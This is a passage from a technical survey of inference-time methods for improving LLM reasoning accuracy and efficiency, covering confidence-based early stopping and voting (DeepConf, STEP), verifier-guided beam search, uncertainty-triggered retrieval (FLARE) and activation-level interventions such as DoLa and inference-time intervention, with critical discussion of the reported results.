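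Common evidence for stopping early may also be misleading. Among traces that are still running, accuracy often falls as they get longer. Zhou and colleagues found that this happened because easy problems finished first, so the remaining traces were for harder ones. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the accuracy of running traces fell by 4.4 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The traces that kept running improved by 20.0 points, but the change in which traces remained lowered accuracy by 24.4 points.

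Other studies report larger benefits. Razaviyayn and Feizi (2026), in *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*, track how confidence in intermediate answers changes and report 25–50% fewer tokens. Zhang (2025), in *Confidence-Aware Reasoning*, reports 40–50% shorter reasoning and accuracy gains of up to 13.3%. These accuracy gains may be compatible with the ceiling Zhou and colleagues found. Zhang's method also removes unhelpful blocks of reasoning as the model reasons, which can change what it writes next, and the ceiling comes from small models on one set of maths problems.

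The way researchers choose a rule's settings can also make it look safer than it is. *interwhen* (2026) reports that waiting for a stable answer saved tokens on all five of its benchmarks without reducing accuracy, while EAT often saved almost nothing and DEER sometimes reduced accuracy. But for each model and benchmark, the researchers picked the setting that saved the most tokens without hurting accuracy, which a user couldn't do for new questions.

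### DeepConf's scores and its vote

A system that generates many reasoning traces for the same question can discard the low-confidence ones and choose an answer by vote among the rest. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced the best-known method of this kind, DeepConf, which requires access to token probabilities but no training.

Its basic score is token confidence, which uses the k most probable candidates at position i:

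Cᵢ = −(1/k) × Σ ln Pᵢ(j)

DeepConf sets k to 20. The score is high when the model is confident, because if one candidate has nearly all the probability, the others have tiny probabilities with large negative logarithms. With k at 3, the earlier Canberra distribution (0.70, 0.20 and 0.10) scores 1.42, while a distribution of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 scores 3.08.

Group confidence is the average token confidence over a sliding window, usually the last 2,048 tokens. A window that long covers many steps, so a single wrong line barely changes it. DeepConf can then score a whole trace in several ways:

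- Average confidence is the mean over all its tokens.
- Lowest group confidence is the lowest window average in the trace.
- Bottom-10% confidence is the mean of the lowest tenth of the window averages.
- Tail confidence is the mean over the last 2,048 tokens.

Lowest group confidence suits early stopping because it can't rise as the trace grows. Once one window falls below a threshold, the trace's score stays below it. Tail confidence isn't available until the trace ends.

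In the vote, each answer a receives the summed confidence of the traces that reached it:

V(a) = Σ Cₜ over all traces t with answer a

Suppose five traces for the hall problem, whose right answer is 160, have these invented scores:

| Trace | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 17 |
| 2 | 160 | 16 |
| 3 | 150 | 11 |
| 4 | 150 | 10 |
| 5 | 150 | 9 |

A plain majority vote gives 150, by three votes to two. The weighted vote gives 160, by 33 to 30, and keeping only the two most confident traces gives 160 unanimously. But if the fifth trace is wrong but has a confidence score of 18, the weighted vote gives 150, by 39 to 33. Keeping only the top two traces doesn't correct this, because 150 still wins by 18 to 17.

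Discarding low-confidence traces can improve accuracy more than weighting votes by confidence. Fu and colleagues averaged results over 23 combinations of model and test, with 512 traces per question. Plain majority voting and weighting every trace by its average confidence both got 83.0% right. Keeping only the top tenth of traces raised accuracy to 84.5% when they were ranked by tail confidence and 84.4% when ranked by lowest group confidence. Filtering by confidence in the first tenth of each trace lowered accuracy to 81.9%, below plain majority voting, so confidence is a poor guide to the quality of a trace that has only just started.

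### The same score after and during generation

DeepConf can apply lowest group confidence to finished traces or to traces in progress, so it allows an unusually direct test of the effect of timing. The version that works during generation first samples 16 complete warm-up traces for each question and uses them to set a stopping threshold. DeepConf-low sets the threshold to keep the top 10% of the warm-up traces, while the more cautious DeepConf-high keeps the top 90%. The system then samples more traces and stops any whose current group confidence falls below the threshold. Only traces that stay above it count toward the vote.

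Fu and colleagues compared DeepConf-low, which filters traces before they finish, with the same filter applied to 512 finished traces. Across 15 combinations of model and test, filtering early used 23–57% fewer tokens, and its accuracy ranged from 1.5 points lower to 0.3 points higher.

This is expected, because with the same threshold both versions discard the same traces, and ending one trace doesn't affect what the model writes in another. The small differences arise because the early version estimates its threshold from 16 traces instead of 512. The top tenth of 16 is one or two traces, so the threshold depends heavily on which traces the warm-up produces. For DeepSeek-8B on one competition, the early version was 2.2 points less accurate with 8 warm-up traces and 0.8 points less accurate with 32.

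The next table shows DeepConf's main gains and losses in percent. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions for school students. The "after" column shows results from keeping only the top tenth of finished traces by tail confidence. The "during" column shows DeepConf-low, which uses lowest group confidence and can also end sampling early, so the difference between the two columns isn't due to timing alone.

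| Model | Test | Majority vote | After | During | Tokens saved during |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | AIME 2024 | 86.7 | 93.3 | 92.5 | 77.9 |
| DeepSeek-8B | HMMT 2025 | 69.6 | 83.9 | 77.6 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 80.1 | 80.2 | 80.2 | 52.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME 2025 | 97.0 | 99.9 | 97.9 | 84.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | HMMT 2025 | 92.9 | 88.9 | 92.0 | 76.2 |

The same filter that raised GPT-OSS-120B to 99.9% on one competition lowered its accuracy by 4 points on the other. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to confident errors. If the model is most confident in a wrong answer, filtering removes the traces that would have outvoted it. Keeping the most confident 90% of traces avoids most of the losses but also removes most of the gains. With this looser filter, GPT-OSS-120B stayed at 92.9% on HMMT 2025 and DeepSeek-8B rose only from 69.6% to 69.9%.

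These tests are also small. HMMT 2025 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. Fu and colleagues repeated every vote 64 times but always drew from the same pool of 4,096 traces per problem, so the repeats don't measure how the method would do on other problems.

Gains are smaller with fewer traces. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) used 128 traces per question and found that scores like DeepConf's barely changed the majority vote, except when keeping only 10% of traces left too few voters. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) reports 43.8% for the best version of DeepConf and 43.2% for majority voting on tasks where a model operates websites. Weighting votes by how confidence changes along each trace may work better. *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) does this and reports average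 improvements of 5.4% over majority voting and 1.7% over DeepConf's tail score.

### Ending sampling when the traces agree

DeepConf also decides when to stop producing new traces. After each one, it calculates the leading answer's share of the total vote:

β = V(leading answer) / Σ V(a)

Sampling ends when β reaches 0.95 or the system has used its budget, for example 512 traces. In the first version of the five-trace vote, β is 33/63, or 0.52, so sampling would continue.

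The consensus rule accounts for a good part of the token savings. With DeepSeek-8B on AIME 2024, a majority vote of 512 traces used 355 million tokens. Ending low-confidence traces reduced this to 151 million, and adding the consensus rule reduced it to 78 million, with accuracy at 92.5% both with and without the rule. A lower consensus threshold saves more tokens but starts to reduce accuracy. For Qwen3-32B on the same test, lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.85 increased the rule's savings from 53% to 70% and lowered accuracy by 0.3 percentage points.

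The majority vote in this comparison always used 512 traces, but plain voting can also stop once the answers agree. Plain voting could therefore achieve some of the 77.9% saving on AIME 2024 without a confidence score. The consensus rule also doesn't protect against repeated errors. If all 16 warm-up traces give the same wrong answer, β is 1 and sampling ends immediately.

### Confidence or length?

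Wrong traces tend to be longer than right ones, so a score could appear to detect errors when it only measures length. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) tested this with 8,000 traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. The table shows how well each score ranked right traces above wrong ones for the same question, the comparison that matters in a vote.

| Score | AUROC, MATH-500 | AUROC, GSM8K |
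|---|---|---|
| Lowest group confidence | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Length, shortest first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest group confidence, with the effect of length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Once Mallappa removed the effect of length, DeepConf's score was no better than guessing. Part of the reason is that confidence drifts slowly up and down over thousands of tokens, so a longer trace has more chances to reach a low point. On MATH-500, lowest group confidence within the same traces fell by 0.74 as the text grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens. When Mallappa shuffled the tokens, which destroys the slow drift, the drop was only 0.15.

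Confidence also dropped sharply at words such as "Wait" and recovered over about 50 tokens, in both correct and incorrect traces. Incorrect traces contained slightly more of these words. Stopping whenever confidence falls below a threshold could therefore end some traces just as the model is about to correct itself.

In simulated early stopping, sampling fewer traces worked at least as well as cutting off doubtful ones. With half the full compute on MATH-500, sampling fewer traces reached 90.0% accuracy, compared with 88.4% for the best method of detecting doubtful traces. On GSM8K, all the methods were within 0.6 points of each other.

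Mallappa doesn't conclude that DeepConf fails on larger models and harder problems, where Fu and colleagues found their gains. For DeepSeek-8B, Fu and colleagues report that DeepConf-low needed 63% fewer tokens than majority voting to reach the same accuracy, so sampling fewer traces was not as good in their setting. Many of Mallappa's traces were shorter than one 2,048-token window, and only 31 of the MATH-500 problems had both right and wrong answers to compare. But Fu and colleagues' results don't rule out trace length as the explanation. Ranking traces by length would be an easy check for any new score.

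### STEP: pruning by hidden states

Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden States as Early Signals*, replace token confidence with a trained scorer. Their system, STEP, treats each blank line as the end of a step and passes the model's hidden state at that point to a small neural network. A trace's score is the average of its step scores so far. The researchers trained the network on 5,000 right and 5,000 wrong traces from older HMMT competitions, labeling each step by whether the trace's final answer was right. The network therefore learns confidence in the final answer, and many sound steps in failed traces are labeled "wrong".

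STEP discards traces when the graphics processor's memory is full, rather than when confidence falls below a threshold. This memory holds data for every running trace, and when it fills up, ordinary software pauses some traces until others finish. STEP instead discards the trace with the lowest score, so none has to wait. It then takes a weighted vote among the traces that finish.

The table shows results for DeepSeek-8B on HMMT 2025 with 64 traces per question.

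| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question | Seconds writing | Seconds waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 70.0% | 1.91 million | 1,256 | 1,526 |
| DeepConf-low | 71.7% | 0.99 million | 1,406 | 263 |
| STEP | 73.3% | 1.09 million | 1,024 | 0 |

DeepConf used the fewest tokens but took the longest to generate text, probably because it must finish its warm-up traces before starting the others. Using fewer tokens therefore doesn't always save time. Much of STEP's speed comes from how it handles memory rather than from better detection.

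STEP was more accurate than majority voting in all 12 combinations of three models and four tests, and more accurate than DeepConf in 10. Most of its leads over DeepConf were under 2 points. When Liang and colleagues changed only the amount of memory available, STEP's accuracy varied between 68.3% and 73.3% with no clear trend, so leads of under 2 points could easily be noise.

The scorer's ranking ability is stronger evidence. Given only the first part of each trace, it ranked right traces above wrong ones for the same question more often than token confidence did, and it improved as the traces grew. Similarly, in the examples in *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (2026), DeepConf's scores for right and wrong traces overlap heavily, while a trained verifier's scores separate more clearly. However, Liang and colleagues did not compare their scorer with trace length.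 Since their wrong traces were also longer, length could explain part of the scorer's success too.

### When token entropy is always near zero

Token probabilities were even less useful in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026), which tested models with 360 million to 1 billion parameters on short questions. One method accepted an early answer if its average token entropy was below a threshold, and otherwise let the model continue. But in 32 of 35 combinations of model and dataset, the average entropy was under 0.01 bits for both right and wrong answers, so no threshold could separate them. Accuracy with early stopping rose from 24% to 42% in one combination and fell from 60% to 45% in another, but each combination had only 20 to 50 questions, so chance may explain much of these changes.

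Mudgal attributes the problem to the models' size and their tendency to answer with a single letter or word. Short answers can't be the whole explanation, because Gabriel and Wang got useful scores from the first token of short answers by larger models. The measurements also look odd. In one example, the model answered "D" with an entropy of 0.000 bits, but five random samples gave D, A, B, D and C. If "D" had almost all the probability, nearly every sample should have been "D", unless different reasoning came before the letter. The measurement should be repeated before the result is treated as a general property of small models.

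Disagreement among the samples was more useful. Mudgal computed semantic entropy from five answers and passed the question to a larger model when the entropy was high. This raised accuracy by as much as 50 points, although it typically used about 640 tokens per question, compared with 2 to 120 for a single answer. Much of the gain depended on the larger model. The 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 gained 26 points on average when the larger model was Phi-3.5-mini, but only 3 points when it was a bigger SmolLM2. Gemma3-1B tended to repeat the same wrong answer in every sample, so its questions weren't passed on, and the method lowered average accuracy by 3 points.

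## Searching again or looking facts up at an uncertain step

Discarding a trace also throws away its correct steps. If only the latest step looks doubtful, a system can keep the earlier ones and replace that step. It can have the model propose several versions and choose among them, or look up facts and have the model rewrite the step using them.

### Step-scored beam search

The usual way to choose among versions is beam search. In each round, the model generates several possible next steps for every partial answer the system has kept. A scorer rates all the resulting partial answers, and the system keeps the best few for the next round. The number it keeps is the beam width. With a beam width of 4 and four next steps for each partial answer, the scorer rates 16 candidates per round.

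Pruning independent traces only stops the weak ones. Beam search also replaces them with further continuations of the strong ones, so after a few rounds all the remaining traces may share the same opening steps.

Suppose a system with a beam width of 2 works on the earlier hall problem, where 8 seats are broken in a hall with 14 rows of 12 seats and the right answer is 160. The table shows three proposed first steps with invented scores. A path's score is the product of its step scores.

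| First step | Score | Best second step | Score | Path score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 − 8 = 4 usable seats per row | 0.95 | 14 × 4 = 56 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 14 × 12 = 168 seats | 0.90 | 168 − 8 = 160 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 14 × 12 = 158 seats | 0.40 | Dropped | – | – |

The path with the highest-scoring first step is not chosen in the end. Its subtraction is correct, but it assumes that every row has 8 broken seats, and its score falls only at the second step. A search with a width of 1 would have kept only this path and answered 56.

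The wider search is safer, but it can't return to a path it has dropped. If the scorer had rated "14 × 12 = 168" below 0.40, the search would probably have lost the right answer.

### The model as its own scorer

The method goes back to Xie, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Guided Beam Search for Reasoning*. They use one model both to write the steps and to judge them. For the judging, a separate prompt asks a multiple-choice question about whether the latest step is correct, and the probability of the "correct" option becomes the confidence C. The score of a partial answer combines this with P, the probability of generating each step:

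E = Π P(step)^λ × C(step)^(1−λ)

Xie and colleagues set λ to 0.5, so a step with P = 0.25 and C = 0.81 scores 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The system selects candidates at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen, so that the final answers vary enough for a majority vote.

With Codex, an old OpenAI model that solved the problems by writing short programs, single-chain accuracy on GSM8K rose from 72.0% to 80.2%, while token use rose from about 300 to 27,700 per problem. Using only one of the score's two parts reduced accuracy to 74.5% or 77.1%, depending on which was kept.

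A fairer test compared beam search with majority voting at similar token counts, using a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters. Beam search scored 46.1% on GSM8K, against 41.8% for majority voting, but was 0.4 points behind on both sets of commonsense questions. Self-evaluation barely separated right from wrong answers on the commonsense questions, and their short reasoning chains leave fewer chances to stop an error from spreading. In the Codex experiments, beam search's gain on GSM8K was 5.5 points for the shortest solutions and 9.8 points for those with nine or more steps.

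A plausible chain of reasoning can also score highly and be wrong. In one example, the question was whether the Norse goddess Freya is a combination of Athena and Aphrodite. The reference answer is yes, because Freya is a goddess of both war and love. The model reasoned that Freya is Norse and the other two are Greek, answered no, and rated its steps highly. *Deductive Beam Search* (2024) argues more generally that a model's confidence can't verify that a step follows from its premises, and adds a separate score for deduction.

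Beam search also needs varied candidates. On a counting task where Codex already got 96.7% right, the search added only 0.1 points. Xie and colleagues explain that a confident model produces similar candidates, so the search has little to choose from.

### HalluGuard and other detectors inside the search

Many hallucination detectors can take the place of self-evaluation. Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HalluGuard*, put 11 of them into beam search, including their own, which computes

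score = det(K) + log σ − log κ²

K is a neural tangent kernel matrix, which describes how similarly a small change in the model's parameters would affect its outputs for different inputs. Zeng and colleagues use K's determinant to estimate how well the model can represent the right answer. σ is the most that one generation step can magnify a small disturbance in the model's internal state. κ is the ratio of K's largest eigenvalue to its smallest, and a high value indicates instability.

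By this account, a high determinant should mean a lower risk of hallucination and a high σ should mean a higher risk, yet the formula adds both, which is puzzling. HalluGuard's results therefore support it better than its derivation does.

The table shows accuracy in percent. Natural is a set of instruction-following tasks, P(true) is the model's own estimate of the probability that its answer is true, and Inside and MIND read internal activations.

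| Scorer in the beam search | MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Natural, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain prompting) | 72.7 | 55.2 |
| P(true) | 67.1 | 68.2 |
| FActScore | 71.6 | 67.7 |
| Semantic entropy | 72.5 | 68.1 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 74.0 | 65.7 |
| Inside | 74.9 | 67.4 |
| RACE | 75.1 | 66.9 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 76.2 | 68.0 |
| Perplexity | 77.1 | 67.5 |
| MIND | 77.1 | 68.3 |
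| Energy (an uncertainty score) | 78.0 | 68.6 |
| HalluGuard | 81.0 | 71.0 |

HalluGuard improved on plain prompting by 8.3 points on MATH-500, although Zeng and colleagues describe the gain as around 10. It beat the next-best detector by 3 points, or 15 problems. Three detectors made the results worse than plain prompting. The worst was P(true), which is similar to the self-evaluation that Xie and colleagues used.

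On Natural, even the weakest detector added more than 10 points, and the other ten were within about 5 points of it. This suggests that much of the gain came from generating more candidates rather than from the quality of the scores. The comparison doesn't include a majority vote with the same amount of computation or a search with random scores, either of which would have tested this.

### Token-Guard: prune, repair, regenerate

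Zhu, Rong and Luo (2026), in *Token-Guard*, check the text at three levels. The first check scores each candidate token:

score = 0.6 × similarity + 0.4 × P(token)

Similarity compares the candidate's hidden state with the average hidden state of the tokens accepted so far. The system drops candidates whose combined score is below 0.4. A token with a probability of 0.05 and a similarity of 0.8 scores 0.50 and passes, while one with a probability of 0.7 and a similarity of 0.1 scores 0.34 and fails, so the formula favours tokens that fit the topic. In the biography of Elena Marsh, "1972" and "1974" fit a sentence about a medal roughly equally well, so their scores would probably differ only because of their probabilities.

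The second check groups accepted tokens into segments. Each segment's score combines its token scores (weight 0.5), how smoothly the hidden states change from token to token (0.3) and how well the segment matches the input (0.2). The system keeps segments that score at least 0.75 and discards those below 0.55. If a segment scores in between, the model rewrites its lowest-scoring token and that token's two neighbours, up to three times.

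Finally, the system assembles the surviving segments into candidate chains and scores each chain for factual consistency and logical flow. It generates again if the combined score is below 0.7, and after two failed rounds it replies that it cannot answer.

The tests mostly consisted of questions about a supplied passage. In one passage, the American football player Frank Gore rushed for 148 yards in the first half and scored on a 61-yard run. The question was how many yards Gore scored in the first half. Token-Guard correctly answered 61, while the other methods answered either 148 or that the information was insufficient.

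Across the tests, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored an average F1 of 51.0 with Token-Guard, 34.7 with the beam search of Xie and colleagues, and 28.3 with no special method. Qwen3-8B scored 54.0, 45.8 and 44.3. F1 here measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, so it isn't a hallucination rate. Token-Guard's prompts also specify the form of the answer, which can raise the overlap without making the content more accurate. On two of the tests, removing these prompts lowered the average F1 from 56.2 to 43.9.

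Token-Guard used about 12,100 tokens and 113 seconds per question, compared with 780 tokens and 10 seconds for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. With a 3-billion-parameter model on RAGTruth, a dataset with long passages, its F1 was 15.7, compared with 32.7 for ordinary reasoning. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't make up for missing domain knowledge.

### Trained step verifiers

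A separate model can score the steps instead. A process reward model estimates step confidence, using training on labelled solutions to predict whether each step is correct. People can supply the labels, or a program can estimate them by sampling continuations, much as FineCE does. An outcome value model estimates answer confidence by predicting whether a partial solution will lead to the right final answer. Papers sometimes use these names interchangeably.

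The difference matters because a correct step can be useless. A step that only restates the problem contains no error, so a process reward model may rate it above a risky step that makes progress.

In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of score on a maths model with 1.5 billion parameters. The verifiers have 7 billion parameters and were trained on data from the MATH problem set, but not from the other four tests. The table gives accuracy in percent, tokens per question, and estimated computation in trillions of operations.

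| Method | Five-test average | MATH | CommonsenseQA | Tokens | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 47.9 | 70.6 | 35.1 | 587 | 2 |
| Majority vote, 25 samples | 56.2 | 76.5 | 46.6 | 14,778 | 45 |
| Verifier-weighted vote, 25 samples | 59.4 | 80.5 | 49.8 | 14,791 | 253 |
| Beam search, step score | 46.0 | 77.4 | 31.1 | 19,837 | 339 |
| Beam search, outcome score | 58.7 | 80.1 | 49.9 | 12,337 | 211 |
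| VGSC | 63.1 | 81.1 | 54.5 | 15,179 | 290 |

Beam search with step scores beat the majority vote on MATH, but on average it was worse than taking a single sample. Multiplying the step scores by outcome scores raised its result from 46.0% to 53.6%, still below the 58.7% from outcome scores alone.

VGSC, the method that Fadeeva and colleagues propose, uses the scores less rigidly. The model proposes one next step at a time, and the system accepts it with probability

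w = (step score × outcome score)^α

If the two scores are 0.9 and 0.8, the chance of acceptance is 72% with α at 1 and 19% with α at 5. After five rejections, the system picks one of the five proposals at random, favouring those with higher w. It builds five complete solutions this way and takes a majority vote. A low score makes a step less likely but doesn't rule it out, so one bad score doesn't necessarily eliminate the right path.

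Fadeeva and colleagues prove that accepted steps follow the intended distribution exactly if the scores are exact. They call running out of proposals relatively infrequent, but it happened at about 46% of steps even with α at 1, so the proof describes the ideal case better than the actual runs.

VGSC used about as many tokens as a majority vote but more than six times as much computation, because a large verifier has to read every proposal. On samples of 100 questions from three of the tests, it stayed among the best methods at nearly every computation budget, which is better evidence than the token counts that the verifier was worth the extra computation.

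### Why a wider search can do worse

A scorer with random errors will overrate some wrong steps, and a larger pool of candidates gives it more chances to do so. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, work out the consequences for a simple case. One of n candidates is right, its true quality is higher than that of the others by Δ, and the scorer's errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best-looking wrong candidate then gets an expected bonus of about

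σ × √(2 ln(n − 1))

The right candidate gets no such bonus, because it has only one draw. Search should help as long as the bonus is smaller than Δ, which gives a largest useful pool of

n = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

If Δ equals σ, the limit is between two and three candidates. It rises to 8 if Δ is 2σ and 91 if Δ is 3σ, so a better scorer can support a much wider search. These limits are lower than necessary for small pools because the formula overestimates the bonus. With 15 wrong candidates, it gives 2.3σ, but the exact value is about 1.7σ.

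Dalal and colleagues then ran beam search on nearly 6,000 questions in ten subjects with three models of about 7 billion parameters. With perplexity as the score, widening the beam from 1 to 4 left Qwen's accuracy at about 71% but lowered Llama's from 59.7% to 54.3% and Mistral's from 42.4% to 38.5%. With a process reward model instead, the same change raised accuracy by 3.4 points for Qwen, 6.2 for Llama and 8.9 for Mistral.

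In one biology question, the search dropped the right path because it scored 0.009 lower than a wrong one. Across the biology questions, the top two candidates' scores were less than 0.1 apart in 44% of selections. Such near-ties are a sign that a wider search probably won't help, and a developer can check for them without knowing the right answers.

These results fit the direction the theory predicts but don't test its formula, because Dalal and colleagues didn't measure Δ or σ. They also conflict with the HalluGuard comparison, in which beam search with perplexity gained 4.4 points on MATH-500. That comparison used a maths-specialised model on maths problems, so perplexity may be a less noisy guide there.

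Trained verifiers also have limits. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with sampling complete solutions. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is right. On GSM8K, search guided by a process reward model led by more than 20 points with one solution per problem, but it was behind with 16 and trailed by about 5 points with 32. On the harder MATH problems, it trailed by nearly 30 points.

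To find the cause, Yu and colleagues examined failed searches that used an outcome value model as the verifier. In 77–89% of them, the language model had at some point proposed a step that could lead to the right answer, but the verifier ranked every such step too low, so the search dropped them all. Independent sampling avoids this because a bad score for one sample doesn't remove the others. Verifier-guided search did even worse relative to sampling on difficulty levels missing from the verifiers' training data.

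The comparison counted finished solutions rather than computation. The search generated far more text, because it proposed eight candidates for every partial solution it kept, and still did worse than repeated sampling. However, coverage overstates how useful repeated sampling is, since a user needs one answer rather than 32 answers that include the right one. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that common ways of picking an answer, such as majority voting and reward models, don't always keep improving as samples are added.

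Search still has no clear advantage in tests that score the final answer. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter maths model and its matching process reward model on 23 sets of problems. Sampling eight complete solutions and choosing the one with the best final score got 72.7% right. The best beam search got 71.9%, a difference that could be chance, and the tree searches generated considerably more tokens. At least one of the eight samples was right for 79.8% of problems, so the reward model failed to pick out an available correct solution for about 7% of problems.

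The verifier's scores were also less informative early in a solution. Their correlation with the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end, but only 0.37 ten steps earlier. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because later steps can still go wrong. But beam search has to act on these early scores, while a system that chooses among finished solutions can use the more informative later scores.

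In Fadeeva and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on the unfamiliar tests began to fall at a beam width of about 5 on OlympiadBench and about 3 on science questions. Beam search remained competitive on MATH. A verifier seems to guide search best on problems similar to its training data.

### Looking something up before going on

A scorer cannot select a fact that the model never generates. If the model has wrongly learned that Elena Marsh won the Holt Medal in 1972, sampling the sentence again will mostly produce 1972 again. A lookup can supply the right year from an external source.

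*Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents FLARE, a method that searches again when the model has low confidence in a sentence. FLARE starts with a search based on the user's question. The model then drafts one sentence at a time, and the system compares each token's probability with a threshold θ. If any token falls below θ, the system searches for documents and has the model rewrite the sentence with them in the prompt. Otherwise, the sentence stays as it is. With θ at 0, the system never searches again after the first search, and with θ at 1, it searches for every sentence.

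The draft shows what the model is about to write, so it makes a better search query than the text before it. But errors in the draft can mislead the search. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, the draft says that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, when he attended the University of Delaware. Searching for the whole sentence could return pages about the wrong university. FLARE therefore either removes the low-probability words from the query or has another model turn them into a question, such as "Which university did Joe Biden attend?"

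Suppose the model gives "1972" a probability of 0.35 in its draft about Marsh, and θ is 0.5. The system removes the year, searches for "She won the Holt Medal in", finds the obituary and has the model write 1974, so later sentences build on the right date. A fact-checker that reads only the finished biography could find the same obituary, but by then the model might have written a paragraph based on 1972.

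On four kinds of task, including writing long answers and summaries, FLARE with a GPT-3.5 model matched or beat systems that searched only once or at fixed intervals. Jiang and colleagues also tried prompting the model to request searches itself, but found its queries less reliable.

*A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (Varshney and colleagues, 2023) adds a check before the rewrite. The system picks out names, dates and other key concepts in each new sentence and uses token probabilities to find the doubtful ones. It then searches for evidence to check them, and repairs the sentence only if the check fails. A false alarm therefore leads to an unnecessary search but need not change a correct sentence.

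Token probability is a crude trigger for either method because it also falls when the model could word the same fact in several ways. One such token is enough to make FLARE run a needless search. *Evolve* (2026) avoids having to decide when to search by retrieving everything before the model starts writing, but the system must then predict what information the answer will need.

The more serious problem is that confident errors don't trigger a search. If the model gives the wrong year, "1972", a probability of 0.97, FLARE accepts the sentence without searching, even if the obituary would have been the first result. EAVer has a similar gap in post-hoc checking.

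Raising θ to 0.98 would catch this error, but it would also trigger a search for most other sentences. A system could instead look up every name and date regardless of confidence. It could also trigger the search with a probe such as the one Obeso and colleagues trained, although the probe would probably miss many errors that the model has learned as facts.

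## Changing the model's activations to raise its confidence

Search and pruning choose among outputs that the model has already produced. Changing the model's activations alters how it computes the next token, so it can lead to an answer that the unaltered model would rarely write. This method needs only one generation, but the system then has no second answer to compare with the first. Unlike a lookup, it can't supply a fact that the model never learned.

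Changing a model's activations at one token can affect the rest of the answer, because the model stores data from its layers for each token and reads them again when it writes later ones. A change in one layer alters what the layers above it store. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) reviews 116 works and classes 48 of them as concerning internal states, 29 of which date from 2026. The review emphasizes such methods, so these counts do not represent the whole field.

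### Favouring what the last layers add

*DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) uses activations from the model's inner layers but changes only the final token probabilities. A model's output head normally turns the last layer's activations into a score for every possible next token. Applying the same head to an earlier layer, a technique called the logit lens, gives an early version of the prediction.

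Chuang and colleagues start from the idea that factual knowledge enters mainly in the later layers. In their example about the capital of Washington State, the probability of "Seattle" stays similar across layers, while that of the right answer, "Olympia", rises. DoLa therefore scores each token w by how much its probability q has grown:

score(w) = ln (q_final(w) / q_early(w))

As an invented example, suppose the last layer gives Sydney, Canberra and Melbourne probabilities of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.10 as the capital of Australia, and an early layer gives them 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10. Dividing the last layer's probabilities by the early layer's gives ratios of 1.5, 4 and 1. These sum to 6.5, so Canberra's new probability is 4/6.5, or 62%.

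The ratio could also favor implausible tokens, because a token whose probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001 has a ratio of 100. DoLa prevents this by considering only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's final probability. For each new token, it searches a range of early layers, tuned on separate questions, and uses the one whose prediction differs most from the final layer's.

With Llama models of 7 to 65 billion parameters, DoLa raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require combining several facts. On TruthfulQA, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose by 12 to 17 points. For the 33-billion-parameter model, however, the share of true answers fell from 62.5% to 56.4%. TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as true, and DoLa reduced such replies from 38.1% to 8.2%, replacing some of them with false statements. When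 asked about the effects of red shoes, for example, the unaltered model declined to comment, but with DoLa it answered that they make it harder to hide.

The gains also depend on the model. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested DoLa on ten models with TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions. DoLa helped the original Llama and Pythia, made little difference to most of the others, and lowered Qwen 2 72B's accuracy from 44% to 39%. In the models examined, the probabilities of right and wrong answers began to rise at the same layer, so comparing late layers with early ones does little to tell them apart.

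### A fixed direction for truth

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, changed the activations themselves. They trained a probe on every attention head, a component that carries information between tokens, in a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. Each probe learned to tell true answers to TruthfulQA from false ones, and the best was right 83.3% of the time. The method picks the heads with the most accurate probes, 48 in the main setting, and shifts each one's output h at every token:

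h ← h + α × σ × θ

θ is the direction from the average activation for false answers to the average for true ones, σ is how widely activations vary along that direction, and α is the strength of the push.

The intervention raised the share of true and informative answers from 32.5% to 65.1% for Alpaca, a version of Llama trained to follow instructions. On Llama itself, the simpler method of putting worked examples in the prompt worked better than the intervention. When each method could use 5% of the questions, the worked examples gave 49.5%, the intervention gave 43.5%, and the two together gave 51.4%. Strengthening the intervention also made the model reply "I have no comment" more often, and beyond a certain strength, the combined score for truth and informativeness fell.

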